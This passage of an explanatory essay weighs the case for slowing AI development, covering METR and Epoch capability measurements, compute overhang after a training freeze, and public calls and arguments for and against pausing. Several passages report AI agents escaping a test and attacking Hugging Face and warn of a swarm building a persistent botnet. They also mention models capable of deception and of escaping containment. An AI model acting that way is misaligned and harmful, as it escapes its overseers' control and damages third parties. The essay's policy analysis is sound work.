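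Feedback loops outside software research could also contribute to explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effects of research in one industry on research in others, and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive when these loops together overcome diminishing returns. A simple simulation that assumes fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere reaches a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. It does not predict when software research will be fully automated.

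Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's loop is strong enough. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that the index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product therefore exceeds 1 only if a model that is one point better raises research output by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

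Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9%). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain from each point to be rising.

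Two months later, METR reported faster development at Anthropic, which is consistent with the loop having grown stronger. The report does not show that the loop sustains itself. That would require each further gain in capability to keep speeding up development without more chips or staff.

A loop can also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts the first one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone makes the second more efficient.

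### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates how long a task can take people before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward.

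By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, the results show that it is good but give little indication of how good it might be.

METR addressed this in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and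 its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics doubt that the trend is a good guide to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected to the earlier version because a computer could check every answer, the tasks involved no other people or agents, and METR had timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The November tasks partly address the first objection. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at how OpenAI's staff use its models. The length of task that the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but the feedback loop depends on this kind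 of work.

The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. It also gives a rough check on E = C × A. If the ECI rises 6.5 points each time E grows by a factor of e, a normal year, in which E grows 15-fold, should add about 18 points, and a year with C frozen should add about 7. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR had already tested Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so Anthropic's models gained at least 11 points a year. The formula is therefore roughly right but may predict too large a gain.

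Evidence from inside AI companies is more direct but harder to check. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes Anthropic's automation index, which divides the company's model research into 378 categories, weights each by staff time, and rates how far AI has taken it over. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. However, the company used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it publishes only aggregate shares. The rise is steep enough that it probably reflects some real change, but outsiders can't tell how much.

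Outside tests have been less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations", in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents, running on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both pieces of research. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though METR found the same weakness in November.

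METR has also compared what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, were cheaper than people only at budgets below a threshold that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The best two found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, then stopped producing good ideas. METR published this in July 2026, before the newest models, and contestants had already found many of the easy improvements. It is still the clearest measurement of the diminishing returns that could weaken the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

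### Overhang

Factories can keep making chips during a freeze on training runs. The stock of chips and methods that builds up during a pause is called overhang, and it allows a jump in capability when the pause ends.

The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a developer's own stock grew at that rate during a one-year freeze, its largest run afterward could use 3.3 times as much compute as before with the same share of its chips. Better methods developed during the freeze would already have raised effective compute to 3 times its starting level, so the larger run would raise it to about 10 times.

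| Situation after one year | C | A | E | Share of a normal year's progress | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 0 |
| Training size frozen, freeze still on | 1× | 3× | 3× | 41% | 7 |
| Training size frozen, first run after the freeze | 3.3× | 3× | 10× | 85% | 2 |
| Chip production frozen as well, first run after | 1× | 3× | 3× | 41% | 7 |
| The same, without the gains that depend on scale | 1× | 1.14× | 1.14× | 5% | 11 |

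So a freeze that holds a developer back by seven months while it lasts may leave it only two months behind afterwards. Developers could close even that gap by using a larger share of their chips for the biggest runs or by making those runs longer. They must already be doing at least one of these, because C normally grows faster than the chip stock, but they could do more of both. They could also use the spare chips to speed up research during the freeze, by running more experiments and more copies of AI systems that do research. If A grew fourfold instead of threefold, the first new run would recover 95% of a normal year's progress.

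Several factors could delay or reduce the jump in capabilities after a freeze on large training runs. A large run takes months, so the jump would not come as soon as the freeze ended. Developers would also be using methods that nobody had tried at the new size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable methods may look unimpressive in small runs, so researchers might not discover them until large runs resumed.

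Freezing chip production as well would remove most of the reserve. Developers would restart with the compute they had a year earlier, about seven months behind, and would stay behind unless C then grew faster than usual. Experiments and AI researchers would also have to compete for the same chips throughout the freeze, so A would probably grow more slowly. If only the gains that don't depend on scale remained, developers would be about eleven months behind. They could still shift chips from serving customers to training, so the freeze would not keep C completely constant.

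### Which input each brake acts on

The ways of slowing AI progress in the table below can be combined, and several leave gaps that others would fill. The table includes slower release because customers' payments help fund the next round of chips, although Cunningham and colleagues note that investors currently provide much of the money.

| Brake | What it slows | What can keep growing |
|---|---|---|
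| Cap on the size of training runs | C | A, and the stock of chips |
| Freeze on chip production | C, and also A through experiments and AI researchers | Research by people, and better use of existing chips |
| Limit on research compute | A | C, and ideas that need few experiments |
| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | The feedback from better models to A | C, and research by people and older models |
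| Moving researchers to safety work | A, through human effort | C, and research that AI does |
| Halt once a model shows a stated danger | C and A beyond that point | Everything until then, and the stock of chips afterwards |
| Pause on all training and research | C and A at the developers it covers | The stock of chips, and developers it does not cover |
| Slower release to customers | The revenue that helps to pay for C | A, and the company's own use of its models |

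## Who wants to ban, slow or continue AI development, and why

Since March 2023, researchers and company leaders have argued publicly over measures like these to slow AI development, and several have changed their minds. Elon Musk signed the first call for a pause, then announced his own AI company a few months later. Amodei saw little point in a pause at the time but now wants the whole industry to slow down.

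### Four public calls

Three of the best-known public calls came from campaign groups, and a fourth, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of the companies that build frontier models.

| Call | What the signatories wanted | Some of those who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
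| May 2023 statement | The world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis |
| October 2025 statement | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
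| July 2026 letter | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and 1,382 others |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the March 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. No leading company paused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harms of existing AI, objected that the letter ignored present misuse and focused on hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to write about AI as a danger to human survival, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

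The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 named a danger but proposed no remedy, so company heads could sign it without committing themselves to anything. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. The prohibition could be lifted if two conditions were met, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether they had been.

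*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the July 2026 letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their personal comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow "a deadly race", while Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies want a workable way to slow development, but weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

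### The case for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most sweeping case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can neither choose nor check the goals a system ends up with.
2. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would have reason to take resources that people need to survive.
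3. It would be able to take them, and people would get no second attempt.
4. This is true whoever builds it.

*Conclusion:* governments must stop everyone from building superintelligence.

MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development. But people can support prohibition based on much weaker claims. Someone who thinks that nobody can yet show superintelligence to be safe, and that the public should have a say, has enough reason to sign the October 2025 statement.

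Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, signed it in 2025. Bengio had also signed the 2023 pause letter, but Hinton had not. Hinton explained that spring that he did not think people could stop the technology, because others would continue if Americans stopped. His 2025 signature therefore moved him closer to Bengio's position. Neither opposes all advanced AI, and in 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

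The first premise most separates Yudkowsky and Soares from people who only want to slow AI development. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that today's training methods give imperfect control, but they disagree about whether developers can learn enough from weaker models to control the first system able to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares think methods that work on weaker systems could fail on that one, when it would be too late to correct them.

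### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei wrote about restraint well before he asked the industry for it. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk almost as a religion and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), he thought that restricting chip sales to China could give democracies a "buffer" to build more carefully, but that the money at stake made any restraint very difficult. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree. He wanted governments to have the power to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous system.

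His September essay went further, and asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's benefits are too great to give up, and if careful developers stopped, authoritarian states might build it first.
2. Since about summer 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors.
3. Safety work is not keeping up. A swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.
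4. Developers can now use extra time to reduce the risk substantially.

*Conclusion:* developers should slow down enough for safety work to catch up, but should not stop.

The fourth premise explains why Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when he asked what anybody would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

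This is a good reason to think a month of alignment research is worth more now than in 2023, but it is less convincing as a complete case against the earlier pause. Amodei also values pacing because it gives society more time to decide how to use AI, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too.

The third premise has weaker support. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test in which the agents escaped. But Amodei reports similar though less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, so the problem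 is not confined to that test.

### The three-step plan

The first step is **embedded evaluators**, independent assessors such as METR to whom each frontier company would give ongoing access close to an employee's. At Anthropic they get a desk, a badge, a company laptop and the tools that internal risk teams use, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. They may publish their findings, though The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the company keeps a "narrow" power to redact. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. A company can take this step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately while calling on governments to require it of the other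 frontier companies.

The second step is **coordination among companies in democratic countries**, which would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One option is a checkpoint at which a model that can escape ordinary containment would need certification before its developer went further. Holland & Knight lists three other things companies could limit: training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei concedes that limits on such inputs may be "gameable".

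Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking American antitrust law, so the Anthropic co-founder asks for government mediation or a waiver. He thinks regulating all US frontier companies would work best, since it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

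**Global coordination**, the third step, would bring in authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements covering American and Soviet missiles. Meanwhile, he wants the United States to preserve its lead by restricting chip exports, protecting models from theft, and preventing unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

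The steps need not happen strictly in this order. In November he added five principles for American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and a limit on recursive self-improvement.

Altman endorsed the September plan the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and might still fail. In November 2026 OpenAI went further in principle, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

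Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would slow only deployment. Although the three men endorsed the same essay, they did not all back the same measure, and none of them named a rate, according to The New Indian Express.

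### What advocates of stopping reply to Amodei

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason applies mainly to a pause that China does not join. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would let development resume as slowly as the American lead allowed. He thinks that lead is far shorter than the slowdown needed, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, slowing only American companies would not be enough, even if they all complied.

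Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes a pause that one company could try alone. The company would stop capability research, move staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if others did not follow. Irving points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could define such a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than writing one definition for everybody. This is a fair answer to the claim that no pause is feasible, though it doesn't show that rivals would join.

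In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz focuses on Amodei's word "undesirable" and wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party took part. If so, Amodei's objection is about coordination. If not, his argument depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence and doesn't see why Anthropic would notice in time if it were misplaced. His question follows naturally from Amodei's own plan, whose most ambitious level of agreement with China is a full pause.

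Supporters of a complete stop think that Dario Amodei has misjudged the size of the problem. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. After Anthropic committed to its 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would come between the take-off of self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, which would make the total delay 12 weeks.

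Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

These replies are strongest against the idea that a pause must mean one country stopping while its rival continues. They give less reason to believe that China would agree to stop, or that anyone could verify that it had. Their advocates would answer that nobody will find out without trying, and that trying has little downside if the attempt is conditional.

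### The case against slowing

President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, are the most prominent opponents of a slowdown. They and their allies don't all make the same argument, but its main parts fit together:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain enormous economic and military power.
2. A slowdown in the United States would help China catch up.
3. Existing law and ordinary engineering can deal with the dangers, and earlier warnings proved exaggerated.

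*Conclusion:* governments should not slow AI development.

Trump holds the first premise. He answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also called fear of AI a "hoax". But he does not reject every part of the plan. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators.

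Huang argues that frightening people about AI discourages the investment that would make it safer. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that two days before Amodei published, Huang had already disagreed with calls to slow down.

This camp often cites the record of earlier warnings. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that no disaster followed, and concludes that the next forecast of catastrophe needs better evidence. That is reasonable, but OpenAI was worried about what people might do with a text generator, whereas in July 2026 agents actually broke into another company's servers.

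David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, says that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need anyone's permission to slow down, and that the prospect of lawsuits already gives companies a reason to fix misaligned systems. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon agents that misbehave. Aditya Sinha, who reports these arguments in his New Indian Express column, replies that OpenAI's agents attacked a third party. Customers' choices don't make a company pay for that kind of harm. Lawsuits do, but only afterwards, and Sinha doubts that anybody could insure against a catastrophe.

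The position of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less clear, but he seems to think each company should be cautious with its own models. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he promised to make superintelligence available to everyone, but also wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company telephoned Trump in August 2026 to oppose a proposed industry self-regulator, and the proposal collapsed. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, nonetheless signed the July letter and wrote that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress.

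### Doubts that human-level AI is near, or that limits would control it

Some opponents of a slowdown think the whole debate starts from a mistaken picture of the technology. LeCun and two computer scientists from Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reach similar policy views by different routes:

1. Today's methods will not produce human-level AI (LeCun), or AI will change the world only as fast as institutions can absorb it (Narayanan and Kapoor).
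2. People will therefore have time to discover specific dangers and correct them.
3. Broad limits on development have costs now, including more power for the few companies allowed to continue.

*Conclusion:* governments should deal with particular harms and leave general progress alone.

LeCun has compared regulating human-level AI today to regulating jet airliners in 1925, since nobody can know which rules would make a technology safe before it has been designed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI may prove as important as electricity, but point out that electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise them around it. They distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it, and would focus on resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whichever system causes it. They think limits on who may build AI are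 hard to enforce and would leave the world depending on a few suppliers.

The Hugging Face attack fits parts of both views. It didn't require human-level AI, so a more capable swarm could be dangerous even if human-level AI is far away. But it began when agents exploited a faulty configuration, the kind of weakness that ordinary security work can fix. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be the slow stage, so stronger evidence against their view would be a sharp speed-up in AI research that didn't depend on adoption outside the companies. METR's November finding at Anthropic is an early sign of such a speed-up.

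### Would a slowdown serve the companies that ask for it?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, because Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing a stock market listing when the essay appeared. He concludes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic.

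**Raising rivals' costs.** Anthropic has already chosen to admit evaluators. Il Foglio argues that this voluntary burden becomes a competitive advantage if the state makes competitors do the same. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than small ones can. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that such rules would stifle new companies. Sinha argues that a system of certified checkpoints would lock in the ranking of companies on the day it began.

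**Spending less on the race.** If the leading companies all agree to train more slowly, each can save money without falling behind. Cartels work the same way, which is why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw a pacing agreement as only such a restriction, even compelling safety reasons probably would not persuade it to allow the agreement.

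**Avoiding stricter rules.** The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the call may be an attempt to pre-empt regulation as pressure grows in Congress and among voters. Karpf doubts that evaluators without government backing could restrain anyone. He argues that banks tolerate supervisors because the law requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at that company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at Enron. The American Conservative adds that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

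Amodei's best reply is to the last charge. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company seeking legal protection would ask for the opposite on all three points. Anthropic has also accepted some expense and delay. Its filters against bioweapons requests accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer, and it has now postponed a training run. Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which counts against the theory that the company is capturing its regulators.

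None of this answers the charge about rivals' costs, which could be true even if the rules were also good for safety. The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips that would be needed less urgently in a slowdown, and companies behind the leaders lose most if checkpoints keep the current leaders ahead. Motives are therefore a poor guide to which side is right. It is more useful to check whether a rule exempts small developers, who pays the evaluators, and whether the evaluators can publish without permission. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's November report, which is some evidence for Karpf's position on the last point.

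### What researchers and the public prefer

In its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing to a rival should not have influenced their answers.

| Preferred rate | Share of researchers |
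|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Almost as many respondents wanted slower progress (35%) as faster progress (38%). They answered in 2023, before the events that changed Amodei's mind, and the "current speed" then was probably much slower than today's.

Americans in general lean much more towards caution, at least in polls. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This question paired slower development with a benefit and the researchers' question did not, so the two results are not directly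 comparable.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for prohibition, polled 2,000 US adults that autumn specifically about superhuman AI. Some 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it or that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. Many of those who would accept it once it was proven safe might be content with a strict version of Amodei's plan.

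## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Delaying advanced AI is worthwhile if the harm it averts outweighs the benefits it postpones. Amodei has a personal reason to take those benefits seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of people the new treatments would have saved. But a year of delay might also prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including those patients.

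### The simplest case

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. A year's delay must therefore lower the chance that AI kills everyone by roughly 0.75 percentage points to save as many people as would die during that year. This assumes that successful AI would prevent all further deaths, that failed AI would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count.

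The exact figure is lower when the danger is high, because some of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let p be the chance of catastrophe now, m the share of people who die during the year, and Δ the reduction in risk. More people survive with the delay if

(1 − m)(1 − p + Δ) > 1 − p, or Δ > m(1 − p) / (1 − m)

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Reduction needed from one year | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
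|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

People may disagree about pausing because they start from different estimates of the danger in this table. For a year's delay to break even, someone who puts the danger at 1% would need the year's safety work to remove three quarters of it, while someone who puts it at 50% would need it to remove less than a hundredth. A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk. If Anthropic's postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, as Lifland's group estimates, it breaks even by cutting the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

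Successful AI would not prevent all deaths, at least not immediately, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach patients. If a year's delay led to only a third as many deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify it would fall to about a quarter of a percentage point. Doctors and drug companies could also keep using existing AI during a pause.

Counting deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. If AI gave people another thousand years, somebody who died at 85 during the delay would lose almost as much as a child would. If it gave the people who die that year only ten more years each, while a catastrophe took forty years from the average person, the bar would fall to about 0.2 points. Other possible benefits of AI, such as making people much richer or helping to prevent wars and pandemics, would raise the bar again.

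### If future generations count

If the loss of future generations matters as much as the loss of people alive today, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a civilisation spread across our local supercluster of galaxies and estimated, at his most conservative, that each second's delay in getting there forgoes the lives of more than ten trillion potential people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it.

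Bostrom therefore concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risk covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. On these figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The gain from a delay has to be a reduction in total existential risk, including risk from causes other than AI. Each year without advanced AI leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent. If those threats together had a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation for good, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a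 rational gamble for humanity.

The argument also requires people to regard it as a loss when someone never comes into existence, and many don't. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's 2026 paper does that weighing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. His first model offers only two choices, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

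(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Neither figure is a risk worth taking if people can wait for a safer launch, so his second model allows waiting. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

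Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, the constant annual death rate that would give people 40 more years on average. This is more than three times the actual death rate of 0.75%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The formula uses m₀ only for deaths during the wait, so the actual rate is better for short delays. In the table below, the third column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the fourth uses the same formula with the actual death rate.

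| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk if launched today | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
| 10% | 5% | none | none |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 5% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longest delays in the last column are too long, since people's risk of dying rises as they age, but the difference is still large. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching immediately is better at any risk below about 19% using Bostrom's death rate, but only below about 6% using the actual rate. His conclusion that high risks are often worth accepting therefore depends partly on overstating how many people would die during a short wait.

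The best delay is also longer if people value distant years less than near ones, and shorter if life after AI is much better than life today. An effective anti-ageing treatment that arrived without superintelligence would greatly lower the risk of dying during the wait. In Bostrom's example, a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years would let people wait 50 years at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today.

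He also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, they can study it directly, add oversight to it and use it to help with safety research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

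A pause that begins only when a dangerous system exists depends on developers being able to contain the system while they study it. Such a pause may begin too late, because the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any decision to deploy the agents involved.

People who are old, ill or poor should also want a shorter wait than people who are young and comfortable, because they have more to gain from an early launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to lose from waiting than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed, and said he would not defend caring only about existing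 people as the correct view.

### What faster growth is worth

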